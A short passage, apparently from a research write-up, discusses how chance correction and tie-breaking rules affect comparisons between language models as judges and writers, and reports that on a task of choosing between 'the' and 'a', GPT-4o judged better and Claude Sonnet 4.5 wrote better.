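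The correction for chance and the rule for ties can each shrink or reverse a gap, as the trivia and summary results showed. The task of choosing between "the" and "a" avoids most of these problems, because both roles use the same stories and guessing is right half the time in each. GPT-4o was still clearly better at judging on that task, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was clearly better at writing.
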